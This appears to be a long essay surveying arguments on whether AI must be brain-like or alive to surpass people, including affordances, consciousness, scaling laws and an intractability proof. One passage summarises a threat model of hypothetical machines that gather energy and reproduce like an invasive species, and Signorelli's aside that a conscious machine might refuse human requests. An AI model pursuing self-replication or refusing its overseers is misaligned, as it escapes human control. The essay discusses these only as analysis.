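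Jaeger concludes that AGI is extremely unlikely within the current kind of AI, however large the models become. He predicts that if anyone ever creates it, "it will come out of a biological laboratory". He accepts that algorithms outdo people at many well-defined tasks, including long mathematical proofs. He also accepts that computers can partly simulate autopoiesis, but doubts that a simulation could capture everything an organism can do. In Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he agrees that engineers might one day build a device with judgement of its own, though only with a radically different design. He therefore claims that a machine would have to be organised like a living thing, but not necessarily made of flesh.

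Organisms also face the endless search for relevance, but bacteria and people escape it because evolution has already disposed them to notice some things and ignore others, as Jaeger says of the bacterium. So the argument shows that a system cannot start from nothing, and a trained network starts with what it learned in training. If someone tells an LLM that their flight leaves in two hours and their car won't start, it is likely to suggest a taxi before explaining how to test the battery, even though the message states no goal and lists no options. That judgement probably came from the people who wrote the training text, as Jaeger could reply, but its source does not determine how good it is.

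Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, makes a more cautious version of the argument. A species' need to survive shapes its intelligence, so an artificial system would need some equivalent of that shaping, and Deery thinks it is unclear how anyone could provide one. Deery concludes only that people cannot currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way evolved species are. A machine could still surpass people by being intelligent in some other way.

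### The engine block and the coconut

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives a more specific reason why algorithms might fall short. The argument relies on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something an object lets a particular creature do. *Computational models of affordance for robotics* (Renaudo, Zech and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

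Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. Besides powering a car, it can serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody could list all its uses, because new ones depend on what someone wants and what else is at hand. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since an object heavy enough to hold down paper can't necessarily open a coconut. Roli and colleagues conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig" because an algorithm can only recombine categories that its designers gave it, directly or through training, and so cannot discover a truly new use.

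They apply the argument to a robot that must open a coconut with only the engine block. The robot might bump into the block while moving at random and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no way to determine that these properties matter more than the block's ability to slide left. If the solution takes several steps, the robot may get no sign that it is getting closer until it succeeds.

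The main gap in this argument is the step from "nobody can list every use" to "no algorithm can find a new one". Nobody can list every prime number either, because there are infinitely many, but a simple program can find one that no person has seen. Roli and colleagues could reply that primes have an exact definition, while useful objects don't. But the robot could use a general model of how solid objects behave to predict what would happen if it struck the coconut against each thing in the room, including the engine block, even if nobody had thought of using it that way.

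Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find this use if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners and that such corners break things like coconuts. They do not count this as discovering a new affordance, because the answer was already implicit in what the program knew. By that standard, a person who worked out the use from the same facts would not have discovered a new affordance either.

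A fixed set of building blocks also limits novelty less than the argument assumes. English has only 26 letters, yet people keep using them to write things nobody foresaw. Roli and colleagues add that algorithms operate only by deduction. This is true of the individual steps, since each follows strictly from the rules and the previous state. But a weather program's steps are deductive in this sense too, and its forecasts are still uncertain estimates about the world.

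Knowing which steps lead towards a distant goal is hard, and blind trial and error would often take far too long. But prior knowledge can narrow the search, for machines as well as for crows and people. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a robot that would learn from experience to recognise and use affordances much as people do. This is only a design, so it doesn't show that the difficulty has been overcome, but it shows that some roboticists regard the difficulty as an engineering problem.

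An example in *Emergence of Organisms* suggests how a machine could gain a useful feature that nobody planned. A floor-sweeping robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit some bumps in the floor near the charging sockets, which helps it reach a socket quickly. The robot would not need the concept of a dent to benefit. If it were rewarded for reaching a socket, it could learn to favour the quicker route.

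Roli and colleagues extend their argument to mathematics. They cite Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared research to stumbling around dark rooms until one finds the light switch. In their view, no algorithm can produce any of these insights. That is hard to reconcile with AI systems having settled several well-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. They would probably say that such systems only mimic creativity by searching through more combinations than people can, but how a proof was found doesn't affect whether it is correct.

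They consider the objection that nobody could tell real agency from a sophisticated imitation, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their account of agency also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a good reason for biologists to use the account, but it does not show that the imitation would perform worse. Elsewhere, they accept that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities" without achieving true AGI.

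### Does a machine need goals of its own?

The word "true" makes a big difference here. If general intelligence is defined to include setting one's own goals, and only something organised like an organism can do that, then AGI must be organised like an organism. That conclusion depends partly on the definition. In the broad sense, surpassing people means outperforming them, so the question is whether lacking its own goals would make a system perform worse.

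Common sense, coping with ambiguity and finding new representations all affect performance, and researchers can test a machine for them without first deciding whether it is alive. Setting one's own goals, however, depends partly on where the goals come from, and a machine can perform well with goals it was given. A chess program did not choose to play chess and gets nothing out of winning, but it still beats people who enjoy the game. A lawyer can likewise win a case without having chosen the client's aims.

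The lawyer does need to be able to set intermediate goals, such as finding a witness or delaying a hearing. A machine without this ability would fail at most long tasks. But intermediate goals can serve a final goal that somebody else supplied. Human goals have outside sources too, since nobody chooses to feel hunger or to fear heights. Jaeger would answer that hunger serves the continued existence of the person who feels it, while a program's target serves somebody else. That difference may matter a great deal for whether a machine has interests, but it is no reason to think the machine would be worse at reaching the target.

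People also disagree about whether an AI agent's actions can come from within it. Roli and colleagues say that its inputs entirely determine its outputs, so the history of its internal organisation contributes nothing. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that an LLM has plenty of such history in its weights and in the text it is working on. LLMs do have a kind of memory, but Roli and colleagues mean a history of building and maintaining oneself. They do not show that performance depends on such a history.

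Having its own goals could matter most when a mind chooses which problems to work on. On Brain Inspired, Jaeger says that people began to see intelligence as problem solving only around the Second World War, and that earlier thinkers such as Condorcet regarded good judgement as the core of rationality. He grants that current AI shows plenty of intelligence if intelligence is just problem solving. Judgement matters because a scientist who asks good questions may achieve more than one who answers poor questions quickly. A machine that could not pick worthwhile problems would not surpass people in virtually all domains.

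People can test whether machines can do this, for instance by having experts compare research questions proposed by people and by AI without knowing which are which. Jaeger says his argument is about the design of algorithms and does not rest on evidence. Yet he also predicts that companies that replace staff with AI will discover that it has no judgement, and evidence could support or undermine that prediction. He adds that nobody can hold an algorithm responsible for its mistakes, but this is a fact about law and society as much as about ability.

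Agency can also exist without much intelligence. Hossaini (2025) points out in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that evolution produced agency in bacteria, slime moulds and insects long before it produced sophisticated thought. Bees can solve counting tasks by flying past their targets in a particular way, apparently without any concept of number. In a 1998 experiment, a crude robot with a simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and Hossaini thinks its limited vision and movement made the job easier. If a machine like this could also gather its own energy and build replacements for itself, it might spread and do damage like an invasive species, without being clever.

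Hossaini therefore thinks regulators should worry less about superintelligence and more about machines that seek energy and reproduce, and suggests auditing the energy use of digital systems to detect them. Nobody has built such a machine, so the warning is speculative. But Hossaini separates intelligence from the drive to survive, whereas Jaeger's definition combines them. A machine with that drive might be no more intelligent than a mussel, and a highly intelligent machine might lack it because, as Hossaini notes, intelligence does not by itself motivate behaviour.

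### Signorelli's three paradoxes

Signorelli (2018), in *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?*, defines general intelligence as the ability of any system to take advantage of its environment to achieve a goal. A machine could have this ability. Human intelligence is more specifically the ability to use the social environment to remain autonomous and reproduce, through a balance of reason and emotion. To surpass people on this account, a machine would need autonomy, reproduction and morality. Signorelli thinks engineers could achieve at least working versions of autonomy and reproduction, but that morality depends on consciousness.

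Signorelli suggests testing a machine with moral dilemmas, such as whether to give the last place in a lifeboat to a healthy young dog or a sick, injured old man. Signorelli is interested in how the machine reaches its answer, because people reach theirs by reflecting on themselves, imagining outcomes and feeling empathy. Signorelli argues that all of these require awareness and the ability to monitor what one is aware of.

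Signorelli derives three paradoxes from this view. The first is that the only way to surpass people with computers is to build machines that are no longer computers. Computers are useful because they are accurate, fast and obedient, whereas a conscious machine would have experiences that interfered with its calculations, and it might refuse to do what people wanted. But this is mostly a point about the word "computer", since a machine that surpassed people would do so whether or not we called it one. Inaccuracy would not stop it from being a computer either, because a program can simulate a forgetful person on hardware that makes no arithmetic errors.

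According to the second paradox, a machine enough like a brain to be conscious would inherit human limits. People find it almost impossible to solve an equation while dancing, and conscious perception takes around 200 to 400 milliseconds, whereas simpler unconscious processing takes about 40. Signorelli's explanation is that consciousness emerges when brain networks working on separate problems interfere with one another. A conscious machine might therefore be extraordinary at reasoning or in emotional matters, but never both.

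Signorelli presents this explanation as preliminary. A simpler explanation of the dancing example is that the two tasks compete for the same limited resources. Even if there is a trade-off, it does not fix the overall level of ability. A household that spends more on rent has less left for food, but if its income doubles, it can spend more on both. Similarly, a conscious machine with faster hardware might beat people at both reasoning and emotional understanding while still having to balance them. The paradox also raises a problem for the necessity claim, because if being like a brain brings human limits, that is a reason to build machines less like brains.

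The third paradox is about whether a conscious machine that surpassed people would be more intelligent than the people clever enough to build it. Signorelli expects that the definition of intelligence would change again. But building such a machine is a different achievement from surpassing people, so there is no contradiction. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, built a program they could not beat at Go.

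Signorelli then calls overcoming humans "a contradiction in itself", yet also says that machines without awareness will find solutions to human problems that are "probably unimaginably better than humans". So Signorelli thinks a machine can outperform people at solving problems without being conscious, but must be conscious to have what people have. This is close to Stewart's position that AI would lack human feeling however capable it became.

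### Can intelligence and consciousness come apart?

The standard reply to the claim that minds must be alive is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. On this view, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and makes a creature pull away, complain and take more care next time. A computer with a state that played the same role would be in pain. If functionalism is right, a mind doesn't need living material, but it might still need the brain's algorithms. That depends on how much of the brain's step-by-step processing counts as part of the role.

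One argument for functionalism, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, is based on a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that do the same job. The person would go on behaving as before, so it would be strange if their mind disappeared along the way. Jaeger objects on Brain Inspired that nobody can list everything a neuron does. Its contribution depends on its surroundings and history, and it maintains itself as well as sending signals. He accepts that a person could remain the same after losing a few neurons to replacement, at least for a while, but expects the process to fail eventually. He says the point at which it would fail is an empirical question.

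Like Hiesinger's point about growth, Jaeger's objection is serious for anyone who wants to copy a person exactly, but it matters much less for surpassing people. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a similar argument, that AGI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not in principle.

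Other critics of functionalism argue that a computer could play all the right roles and still understand nothing. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, takes this view even of programs that play StarCraft at grandmaster level and Go at a superhuman level. Bishop draws on John Searle. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer written questions in it. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand them. Many philosophers dispute what this shows about understanding. But if Searle is right, a machine could perform as well as someone who understands without understanding anything itself, so a lack of understanding need not limit what it can do.

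The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may well depend on life, but does not conclude that intelligence does. Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026) distinguishes intelligence, which is about what a system does, from consciousness, which is about what it is like to be that system. The essay argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Gardels's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* states the thesis more strongly, describing Seth as holding that consciousness is inseparable from biological life. In an interview summarised in Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?*, Seth counts any system with subjective experience as conscious and allows that this might someday include machines.

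People usually have intelligence and consciousness together, but this does not show that one requires the other. Signorelli notes that patients in a vegetative state show no signs of planning, but people also cannot plan without a working heart, and nobody thinks that planning in general requires one. Signorelli also gives examples of things people do without awareness, such as controlling their muscles and processing the meanings of individual words. These are simple compared with writing a novel, so they do not show that every human ability could exist without consciousness.

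But if a program on an ordinary computer did surpass people in virtually every domain, a mind would not have to be alive to surpass people. It would also follow that consciousness does not require life, if the program were conscious, or that surpassing people does not require consciousness, if it were not.

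## Why might scaling systems unlike brains be enough?

Many AI researchers think an ordinary computer program can surpass people without growing, living or feeling anything. They think it needs a learning method that keeps improving with more data and computation, and that this method doesn't have to come from biology. Much of their confidence comes from the history of AI research.

### The bitter lesson

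Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving. A method built on expert knowledge improves only as fast as people can add to that knowledge, and the additions tend to complicate the method until it can't make good use of a faster machine.

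The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, which means trying each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) gives 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play before any shortcuts. Many researchers had instead tried to program an understanding of the game's structure. They complained, correctly, that people don't play chess by brute force, but the program won without playing as people do.

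Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers first used human knowledge of the game to avoid searching, but had much greater success once they combined search with learning. Their programs learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. AlphaGo relied far less on expert knowledge than earlier programs, and its successor AlphaGo Zero, which trained only by playing itself, was stronger.

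Speech recognition and computer vision also came to rely less on knowledge programmed in by people. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to programs that used statistics and much more computation. Deep learning later did better still, with even less built-in knowledge. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but have since replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

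Sutton sees a general pattern in these cases. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs. Sutton advises building in only the ability to make discoveries and letting the machine make them.

This is good evidence against programming in what people believe about their own thinking, but those beliefs may have little to do with the algorithms brains use. Convolution, one of the few built-in ideas that Sutton says modern vision networks kept, came from research on the visual system. Nikolić and Hiesinger don't want engineers to write in knowledge by hand either. Evolution is a kind of search, so with enough computation, evolving and growing networks might one day become the better approach, as Hiesinger hopes. Sutton's examples count against that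 hope only by showing that simpler methods have made better use of the computation available so far. The lesson isn't automatically an argument for LLMs either, which Sutton has since criticised for learning from human text instead of their own experience.

One objection is that the transformer, today's favoured design, spread for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that transformers moved from text to images and sound largely because they suit graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. The brain's cortex, by contrast, has regions with different layers and cells for different jobs. Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and recommends using transformers as one module among several. Specialised parts may well need less data, since convolutional networks reached good results on images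 with a fraction of the data that later designs required. But the later designs also reached good results when given more data. Even if engineers chose the transformer because it suited their hardware, that doesn't limit what it can learn.

### What ten times more parameters buys

Sutton's essay does not put a number on how much more computation helps. For LLMs, researchers have measured it by training many models of different sizes and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

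L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, or average prediction error. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the error is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody's next word is completely predictable.
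- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training.
- A, B, a and b are constants, which researchers choose so that the formula fits the experiments.

The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants had lost accuracy through rounding, and that the original fitting program had stopped too early. With those constants, the ideal amount of training text was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used only 20 for their own large model, Chinchilla. The corrected constants give about 20:

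L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. Ten times more parameters would divide the middle term by 10^0.3478, or about 2.23, reducing it to 0.0366. The loss would fall by about 2%, to 1.9290. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 14.5%.

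The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so the formula also shows how best to spend a larger budget.

| Change from Chinchilla | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 1.929 |
| About 3.2 times both | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 10× | 1.921 |
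| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 1.886 |

Enlarging a model without adding training text soon brings little improvement. An infinitely large model trained on as much text as Chinchilla would still have a loss of 1.892, which is worse than the last row of the table. Developers had relied on a 2020 estimate that, given ten times the computation, they should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. One result was Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same computation as Gopher, was a quarter of its size, and beat it on a large range of tasks.

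The formula becomes less reliable the further one extends it. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) pointed out that it treats the effects of model size and data as independent, and found that it is inaccurate when a model is much too large or too small for its data. They added one exponent linking model size and data, which cut the average error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set of models, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another.

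Long-range forecasts have a worse problem, because curves that fit the same training runs about equally well can diverge widely when extended. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four published sets of training runs for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those chosen by the standard method. When extended to 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the resulting curves differed by factors of between 14 and 146 in the computation they predicted for a given loss. Some of that difference came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example where both curves were within 1% of the best possible fit, they still differed by a factor of about 75.

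Prediction error, or loss, may have no floor above zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 models trained on computer programs. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues had an average error of 1.03% and gave a minimum loss of about 0.2. A more complicated formula had an average error of 0.82% and gave a minimum loss of zero. Scaling laws are therefore useful for planning the next model, but they are weak evidence of where scaling will end.

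### From better prediction to better answers

The formula predicts a model's loss, but not how much a given drop in loss will affect the model's abilities. With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.000, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, more than seven points better than Gopher.

Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are unimportant. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and its key idea depends on one of them. If the model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 50%, the model goes from almost never finding the idea to finding it half the time, but the average loss over the proof falls by only about 0.004. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by a similar amount.

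Predicting human text well doesn't by itself produce better answers than people give, because a perfect predictor would also reproduce their mistakes. If most people who write about a puzzle get it wrong, the most probable continuation is the wrong answer. But predicting text well can also require more than human ability. A scientist reads a measurement off an instrument, whereas a model predicting that number has to work it out from the description of the experiment. To do that well, the model would need to know more than the scientist did before taking the measurement.

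Since about 2024, developers have relied much more on two other ways of using computation. One is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a model for being right rather than for imitating human writing. The other is letting the model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model did better at competition mathematics when either kind of computation was increased.

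A model that usually fails can still solve a problem if it makes many attempts and a program can check them. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100. In 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful kind of attempt more common, so that the next problem takes fewer tries. Go programs improved in a similar way, and nobody needs to have written the proof before. The method works much less well when answers are hard to check, as with a business plan or a novel.

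These methods have also changed which model size is best. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is ideal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now often train smaller models on far more text per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run, and the saving grows when each answer requires thousands of tokens of reasoning. The 2022 formula covers only pretraining, not these later gains.

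Hinton also expects reasoning to reduce the need for new data. When a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it can use the contradiction as a signal to revise its beliefs. Fortune (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that language models could therefore get "hugely smarter without a lot more data", and reports his prediction that AI will outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade. That prediction no longer looks rash, because AI systems were already settling open problems in mathematics in 2026. However, a contradiction doesn't show which beliefs are wrong, and a consistent model could still be mistaken about the world. A proof checker can settle such questions in mathematics, but in medicine somebody would usually have to run a trial.

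Biology contributed something to these gains, since reinforcement learning has roots in animal psychology, but training a transformer with rewards does not make it solve problems the way an animal does.

### Hinton's two paths to intelligence

Hinton goes further than Sutton and argues that being unlike a brain can be an advantage. His summary of the talk "Two Paths to Intelligence", in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), distinguishes digital hardware from low-power analog hardware, which brains resemble. What an analog system learns depends on its own quirks, so no other system can use it. Hinton calls such computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). A digital model's knowledge is immortal in the sense that anyone can save its weights and run them on another machine.

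A mortal system can pass on what it has learned only by getting a younger one to imitate its outputs. Teachers do roughly this, and Hinton calls it slow and painful. Digital copies can share their learning directly. Suppose two copies of a model both have a certain weight at 0.50. Training on some chemistry text would raise the weight by 0.04 in one copy, and training on some history text would lower it by 0.02 in the other. Averaging these changes gives a rise of 0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51. Doing this for every weight gives each copy some benefit from text that only the other was trained on.

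Hinton also compares how much information people share through language with how much digital copies of a model share directly. The blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) gives his estimate for language as roughly 100 bits per sentence. The scaling law suggests that this is about right. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 equals about 2.85 bits per token (dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits), so a 35-token sentence carries about 100 bits. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that models with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they share, which is as much as ten billion sentences.

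The comparison exaggerates the advantage because it measures the size of the message rather than the new knowledge in it. A copy works out its weight changes from the text it has read, so the changes cannot contain more information about the world than that text did. After 1,000 sentences, that limit is about 100,000 bits, although the list of changes takes up a trillion bits. The real gain is saved labour, because a thousand copies can each read a different part of a library and every copy then gets most of the benefit of the whole. A thousand people doing the same would still have to teach one another what they had read.

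A Korean critic objects in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* that released models do not learn as Hinton describes, with thousands of copies instantly knowing whatever one of them finds out. Their training is already over, and a chatbot that seems to remember a conversation is usually only rereading a stored record of it. This objection is fair. The critic also asks what happens if one copy's learning would raise a weight and another's would lower it. Developers routinely average such changes during training, although this can blur what each copy learned. Sharing learning between copies is therefore a real advantage, but at present developers obtain it mainly while they are training a model.

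Hinton concludes that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation" and may soon produce something much more intelligent than people. Besides the ability of digital copies to share what they learn, he points to backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. Copying depends on the hardware, so a program that used exactly the brain's algorithms could also have a thousand copies that pooled their learning. Only backpropagation suggests that an algorithm unlike the brain's might be better in itself.

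Neither advantage means that a digital system learns more from each example. A model can know more than any person because it has read thousands of times more, and still need more examples than a person to learn a given thing. LLMs also get much of their knowledge from human sentences, which carry about 100 bits each. They therefore depend on the slow channel that Hinton contrasts with the faster sharing between copies of a model. One way around this dependence is for models to practice on problems whose answers can be checked.

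*Mortal Computation* (2023) starts from the same distinction but argues that AGI may require at least some mortal computation. However, the advantages it emphasizes most are those that matter for problems like climate change. Low energy use would make mortal machines necessary only if digital ones were too expensive to run, and so far developers have been willing to pay.

### Aircraft and other possible minds

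Supporters of scaling often compare AI to aircraft. People tried for centuries to fly by flapping wings as birds do, but the machines that succeeded had fixed wings and engines. Airliners now fly faster than any bird and carry far more.

Comparing aircraft with birds shows that a good natural solution need not be the only one, or the best one for people's purposes. It also shows that different designs obey the same principles, since both kinds of wing must be shaped to produce lift. In Marr's terms, aircraft and birds solve the same problem and rely on some of the same physics, but they use different procedures.

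The analogy between aircraft and birds is weaker as evidence about intelligence. Speed and load are easy to measure, and engineers had a usable theory of lift, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence. Aircraft also surpass birds only in some respects. An airliner cannot land on a branch, find its own fuel or reproduce. Someone who thinks machines will surpass people at particular tasks but not in virtually all domains could use the same analogy.

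A better reason to expect other kinds of mind is that evolution worked under constraints that engineers can escape. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to pass through the birth canal, and has to build itself from a single cell. Natural selection could reach it only through a series of ancestors that each survived long enough to reproduce. A data centre has none of these limitations, although it has others, such as the cost of electricity. The designs evolution could reach under those conditions are probably not the only ones that work.

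In *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022), Ricard Solé and Luís Seoane, who study complex systems, attribute the similarities between brains and artificial networks partly to engineers borrowing simplified ideas from neuroscience, and partly to convergence, in which separate lines of development arrive at the same solution because the problem has few others. They trace the remaining gaps to major innovations in the evolution of brains that AI lacks.

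Convergence suggests that the range of possible minds is smaller than the aircraft analogy implies. Octopuses and people independently evolved eyes with a single lens, and cameras have lenses too, because all of them need to focus an image. Insects, however, see well enough for their purposes with compound eyes made of many small units. Intelligence could be similar, with a few features that every capable system needs and many others that can vary. If so, a machine might come to resemble a brain in some respects without anyone copying one, and successful scaling would not rule that out.

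### Doubts among AI researchers

Many people who work on AI do not expect scaling to be enough. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

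That majority is striking, but respondents were not asked whether AI has to become like a brain. A researcher who wants to add formal logic to neural networks could give the same answer as one who wants to grow them from a single artificial cell. The result also depends on what each respondent counted as a current approach. By early 2025, developers were already using reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and further work along those lines contributed to the mathematical results of 2026. Anyone who expected the approaches of early 2025 to stop producing progress quickly was wrong, but those approaches may still fail to produce human breadth, because a system can succeed in mathematics and have serious weaknesses elsewhere.

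Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling attracted attention because he had done so much to make it work. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to research, this time with big computers. He did not believe that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. They can do very well on difficult tests but make elementary mistakes in ordinary work, and they need far more practice than a person to become good at something.

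Sutskever soon added that scaling existing methods would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The progress of 2026 fits the first claim but does not settle the second, because a model that solves a famous problem after practising on a vast number of others may still learn less from each example than a student does. Sutskever also did not say that the missing ingredient had to come from biology. People are evidence that learning from fewer examples is possible, but a machine might do it in a different way.

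## Has anyone proved that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data?

Sutskever's doubts about scaling are based on how models fail, and Jaeger's argument about organisms and algorithms is informal. A mathematical proof that no machine can learn human-level intelligence from data would be much stronger than either argument. Scaling laws could not refute such a proof, because they only describe trends in past training runs.

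In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data. They grant that thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time. They call their result the Ingenia theorem and conclude that any AI system of the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

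### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem is about a problem called AI-by-Learning, in which Dr. Ingenia collects examples of what people do in different situations and has to find a program that behaves similarly.

- s is a situation, written as a string of n zeros and ones.
- D is the distribution that the examples come from. It covers how often each situation occurs and what people do in it.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s.
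- K is the maximum length of the program.

The program A must satisfy this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that, in a randomly drawn situation, the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by choosing a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a margin above it. The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

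This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, people might show any of four of them in each situation, and situations are 100 bits long. Choosing at random succeeds about 0.39% of the time. The required margin over chance is 1/n², or 0.01 percentage points, so the program has to succeed only about 0.40% of the time. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't need to find such a program reliably, because finding one in every hundred tries could be enough.

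Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. The examples contain no errors, a suitable program certainly exists, and Dr. Ingenia can use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that building human-like AI in the real world must be at least as hard.

### How the proof works

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². If every method needs something like 2ⁿ steps, the problem is intractable. For n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps per second would finish n² steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but 2ⁿ steps would take about 40 trillion years. More computation hardly helps, because doubling the computer's speed would only let it handle n = 101 in the same time.

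Some problems seem impossible to solve quickly, even though checking an answer is quick. In sudoku, for example, finding the solution can mean trying many possibilities (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Computer scientists call the class of quickly checkable problems NP. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but as of mid-2026 nobody had proved it, so the Ingenia theorem depends on an assumption of this kind.

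The proof uses a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. For 7 × 5, this gives (12² − 2²)/4 = (144 − 4)/4 = 35. Anyone who can square numbers quickly can therefore multiply them quickly, so if multiplication were intractable, squaring would be too.

Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. Either some efficient program of length k or less always predicts y from x, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Hirahara proved that this task is NP-hard in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

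Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. It could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour that goes with it, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 50%.
2. Run M on the samples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the best program.
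5. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some chance of producing a program that beats a coin toss, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. If no short program beats a coin toss, every run will fail. The procedure is therefore almost always right, and all its steps are fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M cannot exist.

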